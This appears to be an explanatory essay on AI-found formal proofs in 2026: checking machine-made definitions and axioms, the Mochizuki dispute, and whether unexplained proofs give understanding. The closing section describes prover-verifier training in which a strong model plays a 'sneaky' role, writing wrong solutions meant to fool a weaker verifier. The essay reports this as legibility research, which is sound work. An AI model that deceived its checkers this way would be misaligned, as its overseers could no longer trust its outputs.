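The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular statement. It rules out a single method that is right about every polynomial, but one line of argument was enough for x₁ + x₂ − n. Someone checking the formal Riemann Hypothesis has a limited number of definitions to read and can test each one. Most of the errors people have found so far are ones that this kind of ordinary checking can catch. For example, comparing four derivatives with five was enough to spot the mismatch in Lemma 8.6.

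## What can people check if the machine also invents the definitions or the axioms?

Experts could check the formal Riemann Hypothesis because mathematicians had defined the zeta function long before Claude worked on it. If a machine writes its own definitions or axioms, people may have no textbook to compare them with. What they can still check depends on whether these inventions appear only in the proof, in the statement, or in the rules the proof must follow.

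| What the machine invents | What a person must read | What the kernel covers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proof | The formal statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms | The whole proof |
| Also definitions that the statement does not use | The same | The whole proof, including those definitions |
| Also definitions that the statement does use | The same, plus every machine-made definition that the statement depends on | The proof, and whether the definitions are well formed, but not whether they are the right ones |
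| Also the axioms or the logic | All of the above, plus the new axioms or rules and some reason to trust them | With new axioms, only that the theorem follows from them; with a new logic, nothing until someone describes that logic inside Lean |

### Definitions that appear only in the proof

Even when the machine invents only the proof, someone has to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that sets out Kevin Buzzard's four criteria, looks at the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

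Definitions that the machine adds along the way give the reader nothing more to check. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem develops Fontaine theory, a specialised part of number theory, and much of Barry Mazur's work on the "Eisenstein ideal". Number theorists already knew both. But the theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader could check it without having heard of either. If Claude had defined one of these notions wrongly, its library would be less useful to other people, but Fermat's Last Theorem would still follow from the axioms.

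People can check proofs that use machine-invented definitions because a definition in a formal system is an abbreviation. Suppose a machine is trying to prove that (a + a) + (b + b) is always some number added to itself. It defines a "blip" as any number of the form k + k and proves that the sum of two blips is a blip. Anyone can replace "blip" with its definition throughout to get a proof in the old vocabulary. The same is true of any definition, so definitions never add theorems in the old vocabulary. The expanded proof would be the same if the machine had called its blips "primes".

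A formal system has to restrict what counts as a definition, though. If it accepted "f(n) = f(n) + 1" as a definition of a function on the whole numbers, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Lean rejects this definition because calculating f(n) would never end.

### Definitions that appear in the statement

A reader can also unfold the machine's definitions in the statement itself, but the result may be too long to read. Let K(x, y) mean that x knows y, and define a chain of relations:

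- R₁(x, y): there is a z such that K(x, z) and K(z, y)
- R₂(x, y): there is a z such that R₁(x, z) and R₁(z, y)
- R₃(x, y): there is a z such that R₂(x, z) and R₂(z, y)

Each new line uses the previous relation twice. R₂ unfolds to "there is a z such that (there is a u such that K(x, u) and K(u, z)) and (there is a v such that K(z, v) and K(v, y))", which contains four Ks. R₃ contains eight and R₃₀ more than a billion. At one K per second, reading R₃₀ would take 34 years. (Logicians know a trick for writing this particular relation compactly, but plain unfolding doesn't find it.)

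A reader can understand R₃₀ without unfolding it, because the 30 short lines that define it follow a pattern that is easy to spot. R₃₀ connects x to y in 2³⁰ steps of acquaintance. A machine's definitions may have no pattern that a person can put into words. The reader would then have to choose between thousands of short lines with no obvious purpose and one statement too long to read.

So far, the machine-written definitions that are hardest to check describe concepts from human mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists every finite simple group (a basic building block of symmetry), including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Axiom's formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the sporadic groups in that library.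 A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. This makes sense, because if the library had defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if one entry were defined so loosely that every group fitted it, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless, so someone still has to check that no entry is too broad.

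If a machine invents a concept that no person has had, people have no textbook list to compare it with. They could work out small examples, or ask the machine to prove that its concept is equivalent to something they know. They could also ask for a consequence stated in terms they already know. For example, if a machine's theorem about its own concepts implied that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, people could read that consequence and ignore the concepts, which would appear only in the proof. A theorem with no such consequence might still be interesting, but people would have to learn the machine's concepts to find out.

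### Translating new axioms into old ones

A theorem can be pointless if its definitions are bad, and false if it depends on a bad axiom. If a machine adds an axiom to Lean, the kernel checks only that the theorem follows from the enlarged set of axioms. If the machine designs a new logic, Lean's kernel can't directly check proofs written in it. People could define the logic inside Lean and have the kernel confirm that some formula X can be derived in it. But every formula can be derived in an inconsistent logic, so this would not show that X is true.

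Mathematicians faced this problem with axioms that people had invented. In Euclidean geometry, if a point is not on a line, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published a geometry in which there is more than one. Nobody knew whether its axioms contradicted each other. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami described a way to translate the new geometry into Euclid's, which Felix Klein later developed:

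| Term in the new geometry | Euclidean translation |
|---|---|
| Plane | The inside of a fixed circle |
| Point | A point inside the circle |
| Line | A chord of the circle, without its ends |
| Distance from A to B | ½ · ln((AQ · BP)/(AP · BQ)), where the chord through A and B has ends P and Q, and the order is P, A, B, Q |

The axiom that two points determine one line becomes the statement that two points inside a circle lie on exactly one chord, which is true in Euclidean geometry. The new axiom about parallels also becomes true, because only points inside the circle count, and through a point not on a given chord there are many chords that do not meet the given one inside the circle.

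The distance formula makes the new lines infinitely long, even though they are chords of finite ordinary length. In a circle of radius 1, a point 0.9 from the centre is about 1.47 away by the formula. A point at 0.99 is about 2.65 away and one at 0.999 is about 3.80 away, and the distance keeps growing without limit as the point nears the edge.

Logicians call such a translation an interpretation. It shows that the new geometry is at least as safe as the old one:

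1. Euclidean geometry proves the translation of every new axiom.
2. The rules of inference are the same, so every proof in the new geometry becomes a Euclidean proof.
3. A proof of a contradiction in the new geometry would therefore become a proof of a contradiction in Euclid's.

If a machine invented new axioms and also supplied an interpretation of them in Lean, Lean's kernel could check that interpretation, so people would not have to find the axioms plausible. To understand a theorem in familiar terms, they would read its translation, which might be long.

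### New axioms without a translation

The old system cannot interpret a new one that is strong enough to prove the old one consistent. This follows from the same work by Gödel that shows Lean cannot prove its own consistency. With such a new system, people can only look for contradictions.

People may not quickly notice that a set of axioms is inconsistent. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published a formal system meant to derive arithmetic from pure logic. The system implied that every property determines a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so the system was inconsistent. A proof-checking program could have accepted Frege's proofs, because the fault was in an axiom.

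People can best check a new system by testing what it implies in the language it shares with the old one, such as statements about whole numbers. If the new axioms imply that every whole number has some property, and a program can test that property for one number at a time, then a single failure shows that the system is inconsistent. People can also look for conflicts with theorems already proved in the old system. A new system that passes millions of such tests deserves more trust than an untested one, but Pólya's conjecture held for more than 900 million numbers before the first counterexample.

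### Stronger axioms can make proofs much shorter

People accept this risk partly because strong axioms are useful. In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length n in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than f(n).

A variant of Gödel's incompleteness argument shows how this can happen. Let S be the old system and n a huge number. We can construct a sentence L which, read as a claim about S, means "S has no proof of L with fewer than n symbols".

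1. As with Gödel's sentence G, a short proof of L in S would let S prove both L and its opposite. So if S is consistent, L is true.
2. S can prove L by going through every string of fewer than n symbols and confirming that none is a proof of L. But since L is true, any proof of L in S has at least n symbols.
3. Now add the axiom "S is consistent". Step 1 becomes a proof of L that takes a few pages, as long as n has a short name.

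If n is 10¹⁰⁰, the shortest proof in S has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms, but the stronger system has a proof short enough for a person to read.

L is artificial, but George Boolos found a more natural example in 1987. He defined an enormous whole number with a few short equations. If 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next one does too, then Boolos's number has it. He showed that a full proof of this in first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" for objects but not for properties, would be too long for any physical device to write out. In second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties, there is a short proof.

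Training that rewards short proofs would therefore favour strong axioms and logics if a machine were free to choose them. A version of the proof in a system people trusted more might be too long for any computer to check.

In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) think it plausible that AI provers are already producing proofs that nobody can shorten much. The speed-up theorems show that such proofs exist, but not that any particular machine-found proof is one of them. The Riemann proof was not one, since a much shorter proof followed within a week.

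### The dispute over Mochizuki's theory

People can also invent theories that experts cannot follow. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers without a common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. In 1 + 8 = 9, however, the primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than 9. The conjecture is a precise version of the claim that c is rarely much larger than this product.

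The papers are long, use a lot of new terminology and depend on years of Mochizuki's earlier work. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) explains the central idea with a simplified version. Raising numbers to the Nth power preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. He glues two copies of a number system together along this power map, so that they share their multiplication but not their addition.

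The map multiplies h, the logarithm of a number's size, by N. The theory is supposed to show that N·h is still at most h + C, where C is a small error. It would follow that h is at most C/(N − 1), and a bound of this kind leads to the abc conjecture.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with Mochizuki in March 2018 and published an objection to one step, the derivation of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. They reduced the argument to a diagram with six copies of the real numbers. Following the diagram one way multiplies a quantity by the average of 1², 2², …, m², while following it the other way leaves the quantity unchanged. The value of m depends on a prime number chosen at the start, and for m = 10 the average is 38.5. Allowing for this difference would introduce an error large enough to make the final inequality useless. Mochizuki replied that they had treated as identical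 objects that he deliberately keeps distinct.

A journal published the four papers in 2021, but the dispute continued. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed. Kirti Joshi claims to have repaired the proof, but Peter Woit writes in his blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi.

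The abc conjecture is stated in familiar terms, and the new concepts of IUT appear only in Mochizuki's claimed proof. If he had a complete Lean proof, people could check it by reading the one-line conjecture and running the kernel, without learning his theory. In a comment on Woit's post, Timothy Chow points out that such a proof would settle the main dispute at once. He adds that failure to produce one could never refute Mochizuki, who could always blame the people doing the formalising. Only a disproof of the abc conjecture could formally refute his claim, and Chow thinks nobody expects one.

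### Attempts to settle it in Lean

Project LANA (2026), an international group led by Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan, has tried to state the disputed step precisely enough for Lean. The group describes itself as neutral. One of its five core members, Yuichiro Hoshi, is a colleague of Mochizuki's. One of its funders, Nobuo Kawakami, offered $1 million in 2023 for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory.

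In its interim report of July 2026, LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their diagram is inconsistent, but says that Mochizuki's argument does not rely on it. As the group understands the argument, he calculates the same quantity in two ways within one copy of the number system. The proof requires the two constructions behind these calculations to match for some suitable choice of data. LANA believes that the abc conjecture would follow if they did. It has no proof that they match, but describes the requirement as "not manifestly false". Many members, but not all, think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise.

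Preparing the argument for Lean has already exposed one vague term. Mochizuki describes certain structures as "linked" by an isomorphism, a match that preserves their structure. LANA points out that an isomorphism exists between any two structures of this kind, so if "linked" means only that one exists, every pair is linked and the condition excludes nothing. Someone writing the argument in Lean has to decide what the word means, which a reader of ordinary prose can skip.

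Mochizuki's own group is also writing Lean code for the disputed step. He sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate a logic that he considers simple. By his account, the project was early in the first of five stages in April 2026, and the code was not yet ready for the public. LANA welcomes this work but says the code it has seen contains many "black boxes", parts nobody has filled in. In Lean, an unproved black box works like an extra axiom. The kernel can confirm that the corollary follows from the boxes, but if one of them contains the disputed claim, that claim remains unproved.

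In July, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) still reported that the original papers do not clearly explain why the two calculations are equivalent or how one of several possible outputs is identified with the data determined by the input. The group could not say whether the proof has a gap or its members had failed to understand it.

Formalisers can sometimes check a proof without fully understanding it. According to a 2026 talk by Lean's developers, the team that formalised a difficult theorem of Scholze's verified and simplified the proof in this way. That team had definite steps to work through, whereas formalisers of inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) first have to establish what the disputed step is.

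### Has any learner invented its own formal system?

No published learner has produced a new formal system that people would need to interpret or test before trusting it. The small learners that started from axioms kept those axioms. Fermat and AI-Newton built new concepts, but within languages that people had designed. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis added no axioms to Lean's. The networks that learned modular addition found their own method but did not produce explicit rules that a program could use to check a proof.

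Computers have found new axioms for an old theory, with a search program instead of a learner. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram searched systematically for a single axiom from which all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", would follow. He found

((x·y)·z)·(x·((x·z)·x)) = z,

where x·y means "not both x and y". Hardly anyone can see from this formula that it is enough. People could check it because they already had axioms for Boolean algebra, and an automated prover derived these from the new one.

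A learner that invented its own theory would not come with such a list. Current training does little to encourage learners to invent theories, since a prover trained in Lean gets no reward for a proof that Lean's kernel rejects.

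## What is lost when a proof is correct but not understood, and how much can be recovered?

People have good reason to trust the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but at the end of November 2026 nobody could explain it in full, including Levent Alpöge, who had released it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich described almost this situation in 2023, as Macbeth (2025) recounts in *Proofs and the tools they use*. His "holy grail" was an AI system that solves the Riemann Hypothesis, and his nightmare was one that solves it in a million lines of incomprehensible code, leaving mathematicians to spend the rest of their lives trying to understand what it means.

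### What a proof gives besides certainty

Mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. This would be pointless if they wanted only certainty, as Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematical Understanding*. One of his examples is about sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are such sums, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². The same holds for any two numbers of this kind. One proof is a single line of algebra:

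(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out both sides, but it is hard to see why anyone would have thought of it.

The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is what you get by multiplying it by a − bi:

(a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

The sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Swapping i for −i throughout a calculation keeps it valid, because both are square roots of −1. The norm of a product is therefore the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares gives another sum of two squares.

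The second proof explains where the one-line proof comes from, since ac − bd and ad + bc are the two parts of (a + bi)(c + di). It also offers guidance on other problems, which the one-line proof does not. If √−2 replaces i, the norm becomes a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. For example, multiplying 3 = 1² + 2·1² by 11 = 3² + 2·1² gives 33 = 1² + 2·4². Someone who understands the argument would also be wary of sums of three squares, because there is no suitable way to multiply triples of numbers. In fact, 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares.

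Avigad argues that understanding consists of abilities. On this view, we can test whether people understand a proof by seeing whether they can, for example, adapt it, predict where it would fail or reconstruct it from its main idea. Knowing that Lean has accepted the proof gives them none of these abilities, and reading every line may not either. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, as well as whether they are correct, and do not think they have understood if the steps seem arbitrary.

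Some proofs also produce better definitions. Avigad mentions the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann extended to complex numbers in 1859. That extension let Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin prove in 1896 that the number of primes up to x is close to x/ln x when x is large. Sometimes the definitions improve only when someone rewrites a proof that already works. Richard Dedekind published four versions of one of his proofs, and Avigad thinks the differences between them are instructive.

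William Thurston made the best-known case for understanding in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Collas (2026) quotes its central claim: "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston's evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought there was plenty left to do and partly blamed his papers, which were hard to follow for anyone without his background. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many people went on to prove theorems with it. This is one person's account of two fields, but it suggests that a run of correct proofs can damage a subject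 if other people cannot learn from them.

### What mathematicians said about the proofs of 2026

OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations is short enough for a specialist to read, but the specialists who tried learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans". It does not show which parts are important and which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

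Tristan Buckmaster, whose own work competed with OpenAI's, called the paper terribly written. He admitted that his rushed paper with Alpöge was not very well written either, but said its introduction at least contains the key ideas. He had hoped that insight into the problem would provide new tools for understanding complicated flows and, eventually, better models of turbulence. Knowing only that a solution can blow up doesn't provide those tools.

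Almost nobody had doubted that the Riemann Hypothesis was true. Hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if it were. Their conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and nobody has to understand the proof to use them. But mathematicians had also wanted new ideas from the proof. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, Understanding AI reports. Hindustan Times quotes Maynard as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

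The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects other reactions, some of them harsher. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing the result. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Maynard was more hopeful and thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it.

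Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In his view, Conrad was thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Calegari borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had taken the book with the proof off the shelf, so everyone could now try to read it. He later agreed with a reader that this image gave Alpöge too little credit, and wrote that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

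A commenter on Calegari's post pointed out that mathematicians accepted the proof of the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of it. The comparison is not quite fair to Conrad, because someone wrote each part of that proof's thousands of pages and could answer questions about it. Alpöge can answer questions about the approach he chose, but he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Still, because Alpöge published his proof before he understood it, other people could start studying it.

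Alpöge's presentation did not help. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's announcement said the written version was not being released because it was over 250,000 pages long. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages. He also wrote that the code "is full of garbage" (Hindustan Times) and that he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

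### Who has a reason to explain proofs?

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), who posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, writes that it followed a week of discussions and that the signatories thought the matter too urgent to consult more widely. They acknowledge that language models can now solve major open problems. But they call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

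The signatories' most detailed argument is about how a solution becomes useful. As 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarises, a solution to a famous problem used to mean that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until, sometimes decades later, it was fit for a textbook. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks, so they optimise for the number of solutions, which may no longer come with ideas that people can use. The signatories also object that hurried announcements leave no time to write a proper paper, pick out what is new or credit earlier work. They also worry about students, because teachers set problems mainly so that students learn from solving them.

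Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, compares mathematical ideas to children, which need years of care, and says that he develops his own ideas without AI. His comments appear in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians thought it blamed the wrong people. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have spent decades counting papers and citations. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

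The mathematician David Bessis makes a related criticism, that the profession does not reward people for writing better explanations of existing proofs. The lack of reward mattered less when the person who found a proof usually understood it and had a reason to explain it. If machines find the proofs, someone else has to explain them. A young mathematician who spent two years making a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis readable might have no new theorem to show a hiring committee.

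The economist Campante expects demand for human experts to rise. He and his colleagues ran an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. One group tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real pictures. The first group came to trust the news less, including their own newspaper, but they visited its website more and were more likely to stay subscribed. Campante concludes that a reliable source becomes more valuable when reliable information is hard to recognise. The analogy with mathematics is loose, because people can already use Lean to check which proofs to trust, so they would need experts mainly for explanations. It is also unclear who would pay, since mathematicians depend not on subscribers but on universities and funders that, as Doğan complains, count papers.

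OpenAI responded to the criticism by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help it review and share new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the declaration. The group can help explain the company's proofs, but according to NPR, it will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new results.

### Certainty first, explanation later

In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when mathematicians began to use symbolic calculation and computers. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood. They can therefore use a verified theorem even if a machine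 found the proof, and decide later whether the proof is worth studying.

There are precedents for explanation arriving later. In June 1978 Roger Apéry lectured on a proof that the number

1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + …

is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of two whole numbers. He relied on formulas that seemed to come from nowhere, and many listeners did not believe him. Other mathematicians confirmed the proof within about two months. The next year, Frits Beukers published a much shorter one based on integrals, which experts could follow easily.

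The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging example. The 1976 proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but they still needed a computer to check them. Twenty-one years after the first proof, there was still no explanation that a person could follow from beginning to end.

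A correct proof that nobody understands still provides certainty, which is worth more the more people doubted the result. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, asks whether readers would find an incomprehensible Lean proof of P ≠ NP satisfying. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists already believe it, so such a proof would tell them little they did not expect. An incomprehensible proof that P = NP would astonish them, and they would urgently want to know whether it led to a practical method.

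A formal proof can also help people understand an argument. One commenter on the post recalls a talk in which Tao described formalising his proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers with unusually few different sums. When someone suggested an improvement to a small early step, the group could immediately derive a better constant in the final theorem, because Lean rechecked everything in between. Elsewhere, the original proof relied on a powerful theorem that nobody had formalised yet, so a contributor looked for a way to avoid it and found a simpler argument. People can experiment on a machine-found proof in the same way, by deleting a lemma or weakening an assumption and seeing which later steps fail in Lean.

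### How far people have got with the Riemann proof

Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that remains after someone has found and checked a proof. He expects it to take time for the Riemann Hypothesis, though he notes there is at least a human author to consult. The first steps took only days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems.

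| Version | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | 17,374,215 lines |
| Compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines |
| Readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines |
| Rubinstein's guide to the proof, second version | 22 November | 265 pages |

The original has over 200 times as many lines as the compact edition, so more than 99% of it was unnecessary for proving the theorems. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the original would take a person more than 16 years to read, the readable edition about 15 weeks, and the compact edition less than four weeks. Understanding the lines would take much longer. The readable edition is almost four times as long as the compact one, so Sernau's group evidently did not think the shortest version was the clearest.

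Rubinstein has tried to explain the proof in the usual language of number theory, in a guide he wrote with the AI tools Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide covers only the zeta function, not the generalised hypothesis. It centres on what he calls the main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on). Bounds on such sums can settle the Riemann Hypothesis because a zero in the wrong place would make the primes fluctuate more than a strong enough bound allows.

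The guide derives the hypothesis in three steps:

1. It proves two further estimates, using theorems from the existing literature.
2. It shows that these estimates and the main inequality together imply the Riemann Hypothesis.
3. It reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical terms.

The guide does not prove any of the 13 hypotheses outright. The Lean proof does not assume them, so this omission is no reason to doubt the theorem. But a reader can follow the guide's argument from the main inequality to the Riemann Hypothesis and still not know why the inequality is true.

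The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The new pages worked out the simplest case in full and listed the published results that the Lean proof uses. Rubinstein describes the guide as a working draft. Because he wrote it with AI tools, readers also have to ask whether it describes the Lean proof faithfully, as they do with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Each of the 13 hypotheses is a definite question that a specialist can work on, but proving all of them would not guarantee that anyone could explain in a few sentences why the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

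### How learned proof shorteners work

Researchers have also trained models to shorten proofs. The main obstacle is that few long Lean proofs come paired with good short versions. ProofOptimizer, which Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this by learning from its own attempts. A language model writes many possible shorter versions of a valid proof, and Lean rejects the ones that do not work. The model then trains on the successful ones, so it gets better at suggesting cuts.

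In use, ProofOptimizer works in rounds. Each round tries to shorten the shortest valid proof found so far, and the process stops when it makes little progress.

Gu and colleagues report the following reductions for proofs that AI provers had written:

| Proofs | Reduction in length |
|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 87% |
| PutnamBench, university competition problems | 57% |
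| Proofs of 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by the AI system Seed-Prover | 49% |

An 87% reduction shortens a 1,000-token proof to 130 tokens. The model removed a smaller share of the harder proofs, perhaps because they contained less waste or because it was worse at finding waste in long arguments. Lean also checked the shorter proofs faster, and provers trained on them did better. None of these measurements tested whether people understood the shorter proofs better.

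### Why a short proof may not be a clear one

Macbeth, who has written some of Lean's tactics, compared AI-written proofs of competition problems with her own versions. Much of one AI-written proof was irrelevant to the result. She explains that the systems received a reward for any valid proof, whether or not it was short or good. Removing the irrelevant steps is the easy part, but she says there are still many ways to prove a statement, and some are easier for people to understand than others.

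One of her examples comes from a 1987 American competition. The problem is to find 3x²y² when x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, such that

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517.

Macbeth's Lean proof first shows that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22. It then tells Lean to try all 45 values. This proof is short and easy to follow, but a person could learn more from a factorisation. The equation is equivalent to

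(3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507.

Since 507 = 3 × 13 × 13 and 3x² + 1 is never a multiple of 3, the factor 3x² + 1 has to be 1, 13 or 169. The values 1 and 169 do not give whole numbers for both x and y, but 13 gives x² = 4 and y² = 49, so the answer is 3 × 4 × 49 = 588. The factorisation also works when the numbers are too large to try every value of y. A program that selects proofs only for brevity might still pick the list of cases, because Lean can work through them in a couple of commands.

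Another example is a 1983 Olympiad problem about a triangle with sides a, b and c. The problem is to prove that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth's solution starts with this expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

It cannot be negative, because squares are never negative and any two sides of a triangle together are longer than the third. Multiplying it out gives twice the expression in the problem, which completes the proof. For example, when a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the two expressions equal 32 and 16.

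Macbeth recommends proofs like this, with a few steps that each call a standard algorithm, because they are hard to write but easy to read. A reader can check every step within minutes, but the proof doesn't show how anyone found the long expression. Poincaré complained about steps like this, which seem to follow from caprice. A longer solution that showed how to find the expression would teach more.

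Training a system to write clear proofs requires some way to measure clarity. ImProver, an earlier tool by Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, rewrites Lean proofs to improve a measure the user chooses. It measures readability as the share of steps that explicitly state an intermediate claim. This is a sensible proxy, because stated claims are easier to follow than a series of commands. But a system trained on this measure alone could raise its score by stating pointless claims, so someone would still have to judge whether the proofs were clearer.

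### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

An alternative is to find out which ideas a machine relies on and teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess from self-play rather than from human games (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. To find one, they took positions where AlphaZero's search had preferred one continuation to another. They then looked for a direction in which the preferred continuations scored higher than the rejected ones. This method finds many directions, most of them useless, so the researchers applied two tests:

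1. The concept had to be new. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept concepts that fitted the way AlphaZero played better than the way people did.
2. The concept had to be teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions with the same concept.

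Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set than on the first.

This is the best evidence so far that people can learn something from a machine that did not learn it from people. But the study was very small. It had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. AlphaZero's choice also counted as the correct answer, so the scores measured how well the players had learned to agree with it, not whether they won more games.

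The grandmasters also saw only positions and good moves, with no explanation in words. They had to work out the connection themselves, which is easier for people who have spent their lives studying chess. A similar method for mathematics would need many problems that depend on the same unfamiliar idea. The Riemann proof might contain such an idea, but it is only one proof, so someone would have to write easier problems that use the idea.

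### Training models to write checkable explanations

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to explain their answers in a way that others can check. They used school word problems with known answers. A strong language model wrote solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judged whether each was correct.

The strong model earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution in its helpful role and a wrong one in its sneaky role. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution and became harder to fool, which forced the helpful solutions to become easier to check.

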